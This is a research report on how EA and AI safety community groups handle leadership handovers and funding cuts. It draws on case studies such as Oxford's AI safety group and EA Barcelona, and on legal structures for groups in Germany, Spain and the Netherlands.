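The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made the most systematic attempt to explain bad handovers. It hired Antonio Azevedo as a part-time contractor from February to May 2024 to work on the problem at EA university groups, and his report appeared that June, according to CEA's *Uni Groups Team* page. Azevedo interviewed organizers and gathered feedback from CEA staff and the mentors in its support program. He had moderate confidence in the results. He didn't report how many interviews he conducted, and he didn't follow any groups over time.

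Antonio identified four ways a change of leaders goes wrong. The simplest is failing to anticipate it. Some organizers assumed that one of their keenest members would take over. Others had talked to too few members individually to know who might.

Organizers can also overestimate how much a successor wants the job. They may know that other groups struggle with succession but think theirs is an exception because they already have someone in mind. That person might be considering other options. The organizer might never have asked why the successor agreed to lead, or explained why running a group is worth the trouble.

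A third set of organizers chose good successors but trained them badly, usually by rushing. The new leaders then couldn't open the group's documents, spent money poorly, or didn't know which university staff to deal with. Some arrived at the autumn fair without a clear idea of the group's purpose. Others lost motivation because the outgoing organizer ignored their ideas.

Finally, organizers followed general advice and missed obstacles specific to their own group. For example, if most students at a university go abroad in the same semester, the group has to look for successors earlier than a guide would suggest. Antonio thought an outside mentor could help spot such problems.

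The study can't show which of these failures is most common. CEA's mentors work with groups that are still active, so Antonio probably heard little from organizers whose groups had already closed.

### Oxford's shortage of organizers

Oxford's AI safety student group recruited well but had almost nobody to lead it. Students founded it in January 2022 inside the university's existing AI society. They wanted to attract technical people, including those who would never attend an EA event. Nine speaker events drew between 24 and 73 people each, and on average 69% of the audience had a STEM background. Another 65 people signed up for an introductory course. The group also ran "labs", in which students spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on a small research project with a mentor.

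These activities attracted people who liked research. When the group needed a new leader, it had many very able members, but few were organized and even fewer wanted to run the group. The person who took over was already busy and stressed, and did it because nobody else seemed willing. They didn't think they were good at organizing, but were still among the best candidates.

The new leader kept the previous year's plan without examining it much, because following it was easier than designing a new one and they assumed that smarter people had already worked out what to do. The group did many things acceptably but few things well. The leader usually put up posters, prepared rooms and kept attendance lists themselves, because they felt awkward giving dull jobs to fellow students. After about a month, the leader was no longer excited about the group and carried on out of obligation, which they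 found hard to admit to the rest of the team.

The next handover went very well, which the leader considered very lucky. This seems fair, because when a group has only a handful of possible leaders, a handover's success can depend on whether one suitable person arrives. A good handover one year is therefore weak evidence that the next will go well.

In hindsight, the leader would have planned for succession from the first day by attracting people who enjoy organizing. The leader would also have cut the program to what the team wanted to run and let each person take full charge of one part. These last two changes make the leader's job smaller, so more people might accept it.

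Oxford's current group, OAISI, looks somewhat like this. Its *Current members* page lists a committee ranging from a first-year undergraduate to a doctoral student. One member helps run the introductory programs and another helps run the project evenings. It is unclear whether the earlier difficulties had anything to do with this arrangement.

### A founder who couldn't let go

In *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, the founder of a vegan student club describes making succession the top priority from the start, but trying to leave behind a team and good systems instead of a leader. About ten motivated volunteers each took on responsibilities, but without someone in charge, nobody took the first step, and people weren't sure what they were allowed to do.

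The founder then settled on one volunteer, who was responsible and hardworking but worried about her studies and disliked being visible. The founder never told her she was the intended successor, for fear of putting her off. As her interest faded, the founder kept encouraging her and stopped looking for anyone else. She eventually left the club for good. The person who took over was a friend of a friend and had never been involved with the group.

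Even then, the founder kept calling meetings, drafting plans and fixing whatever went wrong. The others rarely challenged the founder's proposals, since the founder had recruited and mentored all of them. They began to offer ideas only when the founder stopped talking in meetings. The founder later said they had kept running things because they feared that the club's failure would prove them incompetent.

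The club survived, and the founder's later handover of an EA group went much more smoothly. However, Transition Network's *Succession for Long-Term Success* (2016), written for community projects, warns that when founders keep going until they burn out, the whole project sometimes ends too.

### The recommended handover, step by step

Antonio's recommendations address all of these problems, and other guides fill in the details. Together they give roughly this procedure:

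1. Start 12 to 18 months before leaving. At this stage the organizer is only looking for candidates. Antonio found that this was much earlier than many organizers expected.
2. Meet possible successors. Antonio suggests talking to members who seem curious but aren't yet very involved, and explaining why organizing matters. The vegan club's founder would also look outside the group, for instance among people active in other societies, and would ask candidates openly whether they might want to lead. The most enthusiastic person isn't always the best manager, as *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* points out.
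3. Hand over one task at a time. A candidate might first run the weekly meetings and then the introductory course. Each task also tests whether they are reliable and enjoy the work. If they don't, the organizer still has time to find someone else.
4. Work side by side. The outgoing organizer might meet the successor every week to prepare the events that the successor now runs. Antonio thinks organizers often neglect this because they concentrate on logistics, although it may be what best preserves motivation. SUSU's *How To Directory*, from Southampton's student union, suggests a day of shadowing and introductions to the staff and volunteers the successor will work with.
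5. Become an adviser by the last semester. The outgoing organizer answers questions but no longer calls meetings or rescues events. At Yale's EA group, the main organizer traditionally steps back for the whole of their last year, which a Yale organizer credited with increasing the group's capacity. Regular check-ins can continue after that.

The change should also be visible to members, or they will keep taking their questions to the old leader. Lucy and Josh regretted not holding a party for their leadership team at the end of the year. Antonio warns against spending too long designing the committee, since that takes time from working with the successor.

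### What should a handover document contain?

A new organizer may inherit decisions that nobody explained in writing, from people who have graduated and no longer answer messages. A former EA organizer describes this in *student group organising is hard and important*. City groups face the same problem. The workshop *Succession* uses the invented example of Vaida, who is moving for work after leading a volunteer group for five years. The group's only documentation is a slide deck and a couple of old blog posts.

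The model below draws on checklists from student unions and volunteer networks. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Every account, who can open it, and its recovery email and phone number | "The group email still uses Ana's phone for recovery. Change it by June 15." |
| Money | The budget, where it went, who repays expenses and when to apply again | "€2,400 this year, of which €1,900 went on dinners. Reapply by May 1." |
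| Contacts | University staff, funders, speakers and former organizers who will answer questions | "Dr. Visser books our seminar room. Introduce Tom in person in April." |
| Calendar | Events, and the deadlines that come before them | "Reserve the fair stall by August 20. Open course applications on September 15." |
| Decisions | What the group chose, why, and what would justify changing it | "We stopped the talks because most people came for the dinner. Try again if 30 people ask for them." |

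Outgoing committees need to hand over control of the group's accounts as well as the passwords. Worcester Students' Union has committees check that the recovery details still work and that the club's Facebook page no longer depends on a former member's personal account. Durham SU says the outgoing committee must also ask the university's IT service to add its successors to the group's email address and remove the old members. *organize HANDOVERS*, oikos International's guide for a network of student chapters, recommends a shared password manager, which is safer than a document that many people can open.

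Contacts should include the outgoing organizers, if they are willing. Nightline Association's *Committee Handover*, for student-run listening services, recommends including contact details for former committee members who are happy to take questions. Imperial College Union also asks committees to pass on aims they haven't yet achieved.

The reasons for past decisions are the easiest part of a handover to leave out, because the outgoing organizer already knows them. Oxford's group shows why these reasons matter and why recording them may not be enough. Its founders wrote in 2022 that much of the value of their talks seemed to come from the socials afterwards. The later leader kept organizing talks, which took a lot of effort, and was slow to realize that the keenest members would have come to the socials anyway. The leader wished they had decided in advance what result would make them drop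 an activity. A successor can act on a rule like "stop the talks if fewer than 20 people come twice in a row" more easily than on a general remark about socials.

Organizers often run out of time to write handover notes during their final exams. Oikos International suggests keeping a log of decisions throughout the year, including failed experiments. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends that every leader write a transition document, and treats neglecting documentation in favor of current activities as a warning sign.

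### Does the timetable fit European degrees?

Some of this advice assumes American degree lengths. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* estimates that roughly 25% of potential members leave each year, as one would expect if everyone took a four-year degree. About a third would leave each year if everyone took a three-year degree, about half with two-year master's degrees, and everyone with one-year master's degrees.

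Suppose that students arrive in October and graduate in July. They take the introductory course in their first semester, help run the group in their second, and spend their last semester as advisers. For someone on a degree of *n* semesters, that leaves *n* − 3 semesters in which to lead:

| Degree | When to start looking for a successor | Semesters left for leading |
|---|---|---|
| One-year master's | January to July before arriving | None |
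| Two-year master's | January to July of the first year | One |
| Three-year bachelor's | January to July of the second year | Three |
| Four-year bachelor's | January to July of the third year | Five |

New students arrive every two semesters, so each intake has to supply a leader for at least two semesters to avoid gaps. If a degree lasts *n* semesters, this requires *n* − 3 ≥ 2, so the degree must last at least five. A three-year bachelor's degree has six, which leaves one semester for the old and new leaders to work side by side. The timetable therefore works well for a group of students on three-year degrees if the leader joined in their first year.

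The recommended timetable doesn't fit a group of two-year master's students. Anyone a leader meets during the recommended search period will graduate at the same time as the leader or earlier. The students who could take over arrive the following October, nine months before the leader graduates. If everyone followed the timetable, the group would also have no leader each spring, because the second-years would be advising while the first-years were still learning. A leader who went on exchange in the third semester would lose the only semester left for leading.

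Such a group could shorten the handover. A first-year who finishes the course at Christmas could take on tasks from January and lead from Easter, with the second-year advising until July. After graduating, the second-year could keep advising remotely through the October fair, when the new leader most needs help. Under this plan, a first-year would have to lead after about six months in the group, and the graduate would need to still have time after starting a job.

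A one-year master's student can run a course or organize events, but doesn't stay long enough to follow the timetable as the group's leader. A group made up only of such students needs someone who stays longer, such as a doctoral student or a local professional. Doctoral students may be hard to find, since the organizers of the 13 AI safety groups mostly struggled to attract graduate students of any kind. Some organizers thought the best way to attract them was to offer a leadership or mentoring role.

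In city groups, working organizers seldom know a year ahead that they will leave. They can't plan a handover around a graduation date, so they would need a deputy at all times.

### Why might the second handover be harder?

Some community organizers have noticed that a group often survives its founder's departure and then struggles when the first successor leaves. In one online discussion of local meetups, a participant who had long urged organizers to train successors described how a founder with a clear vision hands the group to someone competent who shares that vision. When that person moves on, there is no obvious replacement. A few people reluctantly step up to keep the group going, but it never recovers its original quality.

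One explanation is that understanding is lost with each handover. A founder knows why each activity exists and can change it when it stops working. The first successor has learned from the founder and can keep things running, but the next one learns from somebody who was mostly copying. Founders whose groups flourish may also be unusually well suited to leading them, in which case almost any later leader will look worse.

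Another participant suspected that decline leads to turnover, rather than the reverse. In this view, groups tend to grow, level off and decline, and organizers may leave because they can see the decline coming. The participant had also seen many founders fail to hand over at all.

Nobody has counted how often second handovers fail. If they fail more often than first handovers, a group is less likely to survive in the long term than it would be if every handover were equally risky. A group with an 80% chance of surviving each of two handovers has a 64% chance of surviving both. If its chance of surviving the second is only 50%, its chance of surviving both falls to 40%.

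A manual may not help much if the new leader feels that the group belongs to someone else. Oxford's reluctant leader thought they would have had more energy for a plan of their own, even if the inherited one was basically right. The vegan club's volunteers became more motivated once they could act on their own ideas. In Vancouver, Lucy and Josh's successors planned to add a project to every course and hold monthly dinners with local people working in AI safety.

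Giving successors this freedom has a drawback. Antonio noticed that a group's quality often drops after a change of leaders, perhaps temporarily, and partly because of new strategies. A successor who knows why an activity exists is less likely to drop something valuable by accident, which is another argument for recording reasons as well as instructions.

The participants in the meetup discussion also wondered whether some groups should close when the first successor leaves. A weak group can do harm by surviving, because a newcomer who might have founded a better one could attend a dull meeting, conclude that the city already has a group, and give up. But later generations of organizers still do some good, and a closed group can take a long time to restart. Decline also isn't inevitable. In Oxford, the reluctant leader's successor did well, and OAISI later made a fresh start.

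A group that can't find a suitable successor can pause and let someone else restart it later. At York, other students can adopt a student society that has no new committee. In *Committee Handovers*, YUSU still asks the old committee to write a handover to advise whoever adopts the society. An AI safety group could do the same by announcing that it has paused and leaving its accounts and documents with a national coordinator. A newcomer could then restart the group without having to keep its old program.

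### Do handover guides help groups survive?

No study appears to have tested whether groups that use a handover guide last longer. Antonio was still piloting his onboarding template when he published his report. CEA spent about 0.3 of a full-time post on evaluating its university work that year, but its review included no survival figures for groups that used the templates. The other guides are based on their writers' experience.

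Comparing groups that wrote handover documents with groups that didn't would be misleading, because well-run groups are more likely both to write things down and to survive. A fair test would be to offer help with handovers to a random half of the groups and check which groups were still running after a change of leaders.

Such a test would need many groups. Suppose a guide halved the failure rate, raising the chance of surviving a handover from 86%, one of the rough estimates for EA groups, to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each half of the trial would need about

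7.85 × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 297 groups.

That makes almost 600 groups in total, but CEA knew of only 362 active EA groups in January 2023, and there were about 70 AI safety university groups worldwide in 2024. A smaller trial would be enough if failures are more common than this or guides help more.

Researchers could test some of the intermediate steps with far fewer groups by checking in October whether the new leader can open every account, has booked a stall at the fair and has a date for the first event. These checks would show whether guides prevent the practical mistakes that Antonio described, but not whether they help a group find someone who wants to lead, which was the harder problem at both Oxford and the vegan club.

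## Does paying organizers make groups last longer?

Nobody appears to have compared how long paid and volunteer-run groups last. The evidence is one survey of what EA organizers expected and the accounts of four EA groups that lost their main grant, only two of them in Europe. Pay can keep an organizer from leaving for another job, but student organizers still graduate, and the pay ends when the grant does.

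### Expenses, stipends and salaries

Groups receive three kinds of money. The first, expense grants, covers food, rooms and printing, so organizers don't have to pay for them. A group that can offer dinner may also attract more newcomers who could later take over as organizers. But expense grants don't give organizers more time.

Stipends pay students for some of the hours they spend organizing. They help most when a capable student would otherwise have to take a part-time job, and they may relieve some of the strain on overworked organizers. But students with stipends still graduate, and the group then has to replace them.

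Salaries go mostly to people who run city or national groups. These groups often lose organizers who move for work, and a salary gives an organizer a reason to stay. It also makes replacing an organizer more like hiring. When EA Philippines needed new leaders in late 2023, its board advertised the jobs publicly instead of relying on a member to volunteer. But a salary costs far more than a food budget, so the group has more to lose if a funder withdraws support.

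### Funding for student groups

CEA used to guarantee stipends to organizers of new EA university groups. According to the CEA Groups Team, it suspended them in late 2023 because it believed the money could do more good elsewhere. It kept paying for snacks, banners and books, and between August 2023 and June 2024 it gave 52 groups a total of $122,077, or about $2,350 each. The team did not report whether new groups closed more often after the stipends stopped.

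AI safety groups had a separate source of money. Open Philanthropy paid their expenses directly until July 2025, when it closed its university program and passed most of the groups to Kairos, which had begun as a mentoring program inside CEA. Open Philanthropy still thought student groups were doing very valuable work, but it wanted to move its small grants elsewhere and believed Kairos could give organizers more active support.

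Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted Kairos $886,285 in October 2024 for work with AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. If Kairos still relies heavily on this funder, a change in the funder's priorities could affect student groups in many countries at once.

Kairos supports student groups through the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group starts with $500, and its organizers then draft a longer budget with an experienced mentor. Covarrubias and Topaz promised roughly the same level of funding as before. A partner nonprofit gives groups with no legal entity a card with a spending limit so they can spend the money. Only selected graduate students can receive a stipend, so a group led by undergraduates remains volunteer-run even with Pathfinder's support.

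Perhaps few graduate students would qualify either. Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can request money separately through Kairos' form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, where they state how many of their group's graduate students will spend at least 15 hours a week on organizing. The median EA organizer in the 2020 survey spent about 10 hours a month.

In autumn 2025, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos's home page, *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*. At least 37 universities must have had only one fellow, because there were 14 more fellows than universities. If a group's only fellow leaves without passing on what they learned, the group loses most of the benefit of the mentoring. By the following summer, Kairos was recommending that all of a group's main organizers apply.

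Kairos has run at least two rounds for 2026. Applications for the spring round closed on November 23, 2025. For the autumn round, Kairos set a deadline of July 28 and promised decisions by August 3, four days before the program began (*Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, 2026). Kairos doesn't appear to have published the number of fellows, universities or countries for either round.

The autumn timetable suits a group that chose its next leader in spring, because that person can have a mentor and a budget two months before an October student fair. A group still looking for a leader in September has missed the deadline, and the person it eventually finds may lack the experience that Kairos requires for a support grant in all but exceptional circumstances. Support grants for spring 2026 covered one semester, so an outgoing organizer needed to tell the next one when to reapply.

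Kairos may already be collecting the data needed to count successful handovers. On its support-grant form, it asks applicants when they will graduate, whether they held the same role last semester, and whether the group existed then. It also asks for an email address that will still work after graduation and for permission to share data with organizations studying group support. Following the same universities over several years would show how many funded AI safety groups survive a change of organizers. To show whether the funding helped, Kairos would also have to follow groups it turned down.

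### How much of this money reaches Europe?

Kairos doesn't appear to have published what share of Pathfinder groups are in Europe. Three of the six organizers quoted on its website, *Pathfinder Fellowship*, studied at Durham, Oxford and Turin, so the program clearly reaches European groups. But Kairos chose whom to quote, and the actual share could be a tenth or half.

Pathfinder's support includes career help, and the organizer from Turin was grateful for ideas about a career in AI safety. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) repeats Kairos's list of places where recent participants had found work, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. The fellowship can therefore strengthen a group while also helping its organizer to leave, so it is especially important for funded groups to train a second person early.

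City groups can't join Pathfinder, but they can apply to Coefficient Giving. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says that it funds meetups for people who share a location or profession. It gives AI Safety Tokyo as an example and says that the funder might support a weekly group for mid-career professionals in London. Individuals and part-time projects are eligible. Applications are always open, and Coefficient Giving expects to decide on most within three months.

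These grants can be small. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hungary* records a grant of $22,450 for seminars, career guidance and support for local groups. *State of EA Poland in 2025, Goals for 2026, and Funding Opportunity* (Szulc, 2025) puts the cost of one full-time employee in Poland at about $3,000 a month. At that rate, the Hungarian grant would have paid one person for about seven months, with nothing left for events. Manifund's *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*, a proposal for AI safety work at a university in Warsaw, lists running the project for longer as one use for more money.

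Other funders offer less. According to Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF*, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a grantmaker for the EA movement, gave $375,700 to EA groups in 2024. It gave only $86,574 to community building around particular causes or careers, the category that would best fit an AI safety group. A city group that wants to pay an AI safety organizer may therefore have only one large funder to ask.

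### Are groups with full-time organizers more stable?

The 2019 survey of EA groups comes closest to comparing paid and unpaid organizers. The median full-time organizer gave their group a 61–70% chance of continuing after the current organizers left, compared with 51–60% for part-timers. Only 16 respondents were full-time, which Moss considered too few to detect a relationship reliably.

Full-time organizers are not necessarily paid. Ten of the 16 held a grant from CEA, but the survey does not show how the other six supported themselves. The question was also about organizers leaving, not funding ending. Someone could reasonably expect a group to replace an employee who left but fear that it would collapse without its grant.

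In the survey, four of the 21 groups whose organizers were almost certain that they would continue had a CEA grant (19%), compared with 17 of all 176 groups (10%). This difference could be due to chance. If grants had nothing to do with confidence, four or more of the 21 would still have held one about one time in eight. That probability could be nearer one in four, because the survey's percentages suggest that only about 140 groups answered the question.

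Even a large difference in survival between funded and unfunded groups would not show that money makes groups last. Funders try to choose good groups, and Moss noted that organizers might go full-time only once their group was already successful. Suppose there are 50 strong groups with a 90% chance of surviving their next change of organizers, and 50 weak ones with a 30% chance. A funder picks 20 of the strong groups, and its money has no effect. On average, 90% of the funded groups will survive, compared with about 53% of the others.

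A fairer comparison would be between groups that narrowly won funding and groups that narrowly missed it, since these should be of similar quality. Funders have the application scores to do this, but none appears to have published such a study. Funding cuts also provide evidence, because they show what happens to a group when paid work suddenly stops.

### How EA Barcelona gained and lost its funding

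EA Barcelona began as a casual meetup around 2021 and was barely active by the start of 2023. EAIF then funded it from May 2023 to December 2025. The group's two paid organizers, Melanie Brennan and Anthony Lara, published an account of this period in January 2026, *The reality of long-term EA community building*. They report that the funding never paid for more than the equivalent of 1.2 full-time jobs (1.2 FTE).

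Brennan started alone and part-time, with help from volunteers. The group grew from a handful of active members to about 20 by the end of 2023, about 37 a year later, and about 50 by the end of 2025, when about 100 other people were loosely connected to it. The number of members highly engaged in EA grew more slowly, from 12 to 20 over the last two years. These are the organizers' own counts, and nobody knows how the group would have grown with volunteers alone.

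The group also survived a change of staff during this time. Ricard Soler joined Brennan in 2024 and left the following year to work on vegan outreach. Lara, a member and volunteer since 2023, took the paid position in March 2025. Brennan stayed throughout, and the group had both a candidate who knew it well and the money to employ him. The same departure could have been much more disruptive if the group had relied on one full-time organizer instead of two part-timers.

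By 2025, the organizers were supporting groups elsewhere in Spain as well as their own. They helped EA Madrid through a change of leaders, advised AI Safety Barcelona, and ran a retreat for 22 people from across the country. They hoped to found a national organization in 2026.

In late October 2025, EAIF told the organizers that their group no longer met its standard for funding and advised them not to apply again in 2026. It gave no specific reasons. It also cut the budget for September to December, some of which paid for work they had already done. The organizers spent nearly a month negotiating an exit grant to cover their commitments until the end of the year. They thought the timing resulted from when EAIF happened to process their application.

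They looked for other funding but found no stable source of income for 2026. Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors that supports EA organizations, rejected their application. They also contacted Coefficient Giving and CEA, considered crowdfunding and approached individual supporters. In hindsight, they thought they had put so much effort into events that they had neglected relationships with funders and built no financial reserve.

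Brennan and Lara stopped looking in early January. Brennan had lived on yearly grants for almost three years, with waits of one to three months between them. Lara had taken the job partly in the hope of stability. Both judged that several more months without a guaranteed income was too great a personal risk.

The two organizers planned to hand the group over to volunteers, who would keep the weekly announcements, coworking sessions and social events. Talks and book clubs would continue only if enough people offered to run them. The organizers expected the group to lose momentum and probably members. They would still help occasionally, and neither had announced plans to leave the city, so the group kept their knowledge and contacts but lost most of their working time, which may be harder to replace.

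EAIF didn't explain its refusal, but a lack of money may not have been the reason. In *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, Jamie wrote that the fund was not short of money. Brennan and Lara suspected that funders had come to favor poorer countries and programs with a clear record of placing people in important jobs.

### Three groups that kept some paid staff

Brennan and Lara thought that EA Poland, EA Philippines and EA New Zealand, which had all lost EAIF support earlier, had received more notice than they themselves had. This seems true of New Zealand and slightly true of the Philippines, but less so of Poland. EA Poland described its November 2023 cut as unexpected and had enough money to pay its team of three for another two months, about as long as Barcelona had.

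EA Poland survived on individual donations from February 2024 and later won new grants. Its paid staff fell from 2⅔ full-time equivalents (FTE) in November 2023 to 2 FTE in January 2025, when a co-director stepped down. The organizers chose projects that could outlast their jobs, such as Polish translations of popular EA books. They founded no new city groups in 2024, and only ten people took their introductory course, which volunteers kept going. EA Poland (2024) reported that the volunteer-run meetups in Warsaw and Kraków continued to attract newcomers every month.

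The Polish organizers predicted that if they raised enough money for 2024, they would have a better than 90% chance of securing a lasting income for at least one full-time employee. They raised the money, but two years after the prediction Szulc had secured funding for only 0.7 of a full-time position for all of 2026. The group had become much less dependent on any one funder, with 24 regular donors covering about a quarter of the budget, up from almost nothing, but its two main grants were about to end.

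EA Poland still depended heavily on individual employees. When the communications manager went on sick leave for four months in 2025, Szulc was the only person on the payroll, and fundraising outside EA had to wait. Meanwhile, four organizers ran AI Safety Poland's talks, meetups, career advice and website without raising money separately. Szulc expected EA Poland's staff to give them no more than two to four hours a week in 2026.

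EA Philippines learned in August 2023 that EAIF would not renew its grant, which ended in September. EAIF gave it two more months of funding as an exit grant. Because EAIF was short of money, it didn't evaluate the group's work in depth, so the decision probably didn't reflect the quality of that work. The board hired new leaders in December, but they had to raise the money for their own salaries, at hourly rates 40% lower than before.

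The new full-time director, though paid, resigned in January 2024 because of other commitments, and the two half-time deputies took over. EA Philippines estimated that this delayed its plans by three to four months. A salary can attract candidates from outside a group, but few people had applied the first time, which was partly why the board decided against another search.

Fundraising took another four to five months and raised about $53,500, more than the group had asked for. EA Philippines (2025) described its funding as diversified, although 82% came from the same circle of donors that later turned down the Barcelona group. In the year to March 2025, the group spent only about half of the money, and over four-fifths of that spending was on staff. The remainder would cover nearly another year's costs, which should give the group more time to respond to the next funding cut.

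EA New Zealand came to depend on paid staff to run its donation service. Volunteers ran it from 2016 to 2020, followed by part-time employees and, from 2022, a full-time one. By then, donors were giving more than NZ$1 million a year through the service, ten times as much as at the start. When EAIF decided that the service no longer fit its priorities, the group had money until October 2024. The group warned in *Effective Giving in New Zealand* that it would probably have to wind down without a new funder.

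Two donors gave $25,000 each, and the group later reported that the money had let it continue and strengthen its finances. Its appeal for help had the advantage of showing that every dollar spent brought in about $16 for charities. An AI safety group that runs courses and socials has no equally simple figure. The service also depended on one manager, Rowan Clements. EA NZ said that one of the first things it would buy with extra donations was a better password manager, which would make handovers more secure.

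| Group | Money left when funding was cut | Main funding afterwards | Organizers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Barcelona | About two months | None found | Volunteers |
| EA Poland | About two months | Individual donors, then new grants | Paid staff, fewer than before |
| EA Philippines | About three months | One circle of donors | Two half-time directors, later a third employee |
| EA New Zealand | Until October 2024 | Two gifts of $25,000 | One manager |

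None of the four groups had closed when it last reported, but this sample makes survival look more likely than it is. Groups that collapse after a cut are less likely to write about it, and Barcelona published its account only a month after its pay ended. Three of the four are national groups, which have more potential donors than a club in Groningen or Bergen. Groups can also go dormant, as EA Poland did twice in the decade before the cut.

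### When does pay make a group more secure?

Paying an organizer may make them less likely to leave, but it adds the risk that the grant will end. These two effects can cancel out. As a hypothetical volunteer case, suppose an organizer has a 40% chance of leaving in a given year and, if they leave, a 35% chance of not being replaced. The group then has a 14% chance of failing that year.

Now suppose the group pays its organizer. The chance of a departure falls to 20%, and the group fails to replace a departing organizer only 20% of the time, so the risk from turnover is 4%. But there is also a 25% chance that the funder will not renew the grant, and in half of those cases the group fails to go back to volunteers. That adds 12.5%, for a total risk of about 16%, slightly higher than the unpaid group's.

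The result changes if volunteers already run the most important activities. If only one in five grant cuts would end the group, the risk from losing the grant falls to 5%, and the total risk to about 9%. Poland is the closest real example, since volunteers kept the meetups going while the paid staff looked for money. A group can prepare for a cut by having volunteers run its introductory course and using paid time for activities it could stop without closing, such as retreats or extra talks.

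However, paid organizers might do more good by running the course themselves. A group with a reliable multi-year grant could reasonably accept the risk, but few groups seem to have one. In a comment on Barcelona's account, a community builder named Guillaume guessed that fewer than 50 people in the world earned most of their income from general EA community building, and that perhaps fewer than 30 had done so for over two years. If that is roughly right, many paid organizers have been in their jobs for no longer than a student leads a university group.

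Longer grants would help, but funders have reason to avoid them because a group that was promising three years ago may no longer be useful. In the discussion of EA Poland's funding cut, one commenter proposed making fewer grants and structuring them more like employment contracts, with the funder taking some responsibility for the results. Another preferred to keep funding one grant at a time and hire coaches to help people find new careers when their grants ended, which would make a cut easier for the organizer but wouldn't help the group.

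Groups also need enough warning to replace a lost grant. Coefficient Giving expects to make most decisions within three months, EA Funds may take about two, and EA Philippines needed four or five months for its whole search for funding. A reserve of six months' money would cover any of these. EA Barcelona had about one month's money left after negotiating its exit grant.

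## Do legal status, elected boards and university ties help a group outlast its founders?

When the founder of an informal group leaves, the group may lose its grant money, its domain name and its contacts at venues and the university, because these were tied to the founder's bank account, payment card and personal relationships. A legal entity or a recognized student society can hold most of these for the next organizer. Neither provides a willing successor, although elections and grants for board members may make it harder to delay looking for one.

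In the 2019 survey of EA groups, a lack of suitable successors was the most common reason organizers gave for why their group might end. Legal arrangements can help a successor get hold of the group's money, rooms and accounts, but the group has to find a successor first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 70% chance of finding a successor, who then has a 90% chance of getting hold of these assets. The handover would succeed 63% of the time. Perfect legal arrangements would raise that to 70%, while a 90% chance of finding a successor would raise it to 81%.

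| | Registered association | Recognized student society | Fiscal sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Its own bank account | Depends on the university or student union | The sponsor holds it |
| Domain name | Can own it | Can own it only if it is also a legal entity | Depends on the agreement |
| Rooms | Can sign a lease | Can usually book university rooms for free | No help |
| Standing with the university | None automatically | Yes, until the university withdraws it | None |

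### German and Spanish associations

The usual German legal form is the *eingetragener Verein* (e.V.), or registered association. According to the Hesse justice ministry's *Das Vereinsrecht* (2023), at least seven founding members sign written statutes and choose a board, which applies to the local court with officially certified signatures. Once registered, the association can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Its members normally elect the board for a term set in the statutes.

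Outgoing board members have a legal duty to give the association whatever they received in that role, including documents. In practice, few students would sue a friend who forgot to hand over a password. Members own no share of the association's assets, according to VIBSS's *Die Mitglieder des Vereins*, a guide for German sports clubs, so a founder cannot leave with part of the money.

The board must notify the court whenever its members change, again with certified signatures, but not when the same people are re-elected. A student group with a new board every autumn therefore has to do the paperwork every year, while a city group with a stable board can avoid it. If the students forget, the register will still name people who have left, and a bank may continue to treat them as in charge.

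German associations can also create other bodies alongside the board. A group could put a doctoral student and two local professionals on the legal board, and let students elect a separate committee each year to run the courses and events. The committee could then change without a new filing.

The Spanish *asociación* is easier for a small group to start, because it needs only three founders. Spain's general law on nonprofit associations, *Ley Orgánica 1/2002, de 22 de marzo, reguladora del Derecho de Asociación* (Boletín Oficial del Estado [BOE], 2002), requires a general assembly of members at least once a year, along with accounts, minutes and an up-to-date list of members. Some regions have their own laws. According to the preamble to one of them (BOE, 2011), it makes no sense to require a separate board in a small association if the same people make up the general assembly. That describes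 many AI safety groups, where the organizers may be the only members who come every week.

### What happens if nobody stands for the board?

In Germany, a board's term can end before anyone has agreed to take over. The Hessian Ministry of Justice recommends writing into the statutes that the old board stays in office until the next election. Someone can then still sign for the group, but that person may have graduated and moved abroad a year earlier.

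If a group has no board, the German Civil Code lets the local court appoint one temporarily in urgent cases, at the request of anyone with a legitimate stake in the matter (Lexmea, *§ 29 BGB*). A court-appointed board member could deal with a tax return or an unpaid bill, but the group would still need someone to run its course in October.

The association can also outlast all its activities, because it exists until its members vote to dissolve it, normally by a three-quarters majority, or until it has no members left. The court can withdraw its legal capacity if membership falls below three, but a dozen graduates who never cancelled their membership are enough to prevent that. Measuring survival by entries in the register would therefore count some dormant groups as survivors.

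An inactive association can still be useful to someone who wants to restart the group. Its bank account and statutes may still exist, and unless the statutes set a higher quorum, a properly called meeting is valid with only one member present.

### Dutch boards and board grants

Dutch student associations usually choose a new board every year. This gives the old board a deadline for finding successors, but it also means more handovers. If a group has a 65% chance of surviving each handover and its leaders serve two years, it has a 42% chance of lasting four years. For a group with annual boards to do as well, the fixed election date would have to raise the chance of surviving each handover to about 81%.

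Many Dutch universities also pay board members of recognized organizations, as compensation for falling behind in their studies. The University of Groningen pays €491.96 per "grant month" in 2026–27 (Rijksuniversiteit Groningen, 2026). It gives each organization a number of months to divide among its board, up to six per person (about €2,950). An organization with the lowest qualifying score gets four months. If four board members shared them equally, each would receive about €490 for a year's work.

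To get the final grant, a board member needs a signed statement from the next board that the member served the whole year. Without a successor, there is nobody to sign it. This gives the outgoing board a financial reason to find someone, although they might accept anyone willing to sign.

A student with six grant months may also qualify for a year without tuition fees, as long as they take no courses or exams. The extra year could matter more to a group than the money. Under the timetable that handover guides recommend, a student on a two-year master's can lead for one semester. An extra year raises that to three semesters, the same as for a three-year bachelor's. But €2,950 spread over twelve months is about €246 a month, so the student would need savings or another income.

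The conditions are demanding for a small club. An organization needs notarized statutes, an entry in the Chamber of Commerce register, annual accounts and enough activities to keep a board busy all year. In most categories it must also have at least 75 members. Everyone on the executive board must be a student or have been enrolled within the previous twelve months, which excludes the local professionals who might stay longest.

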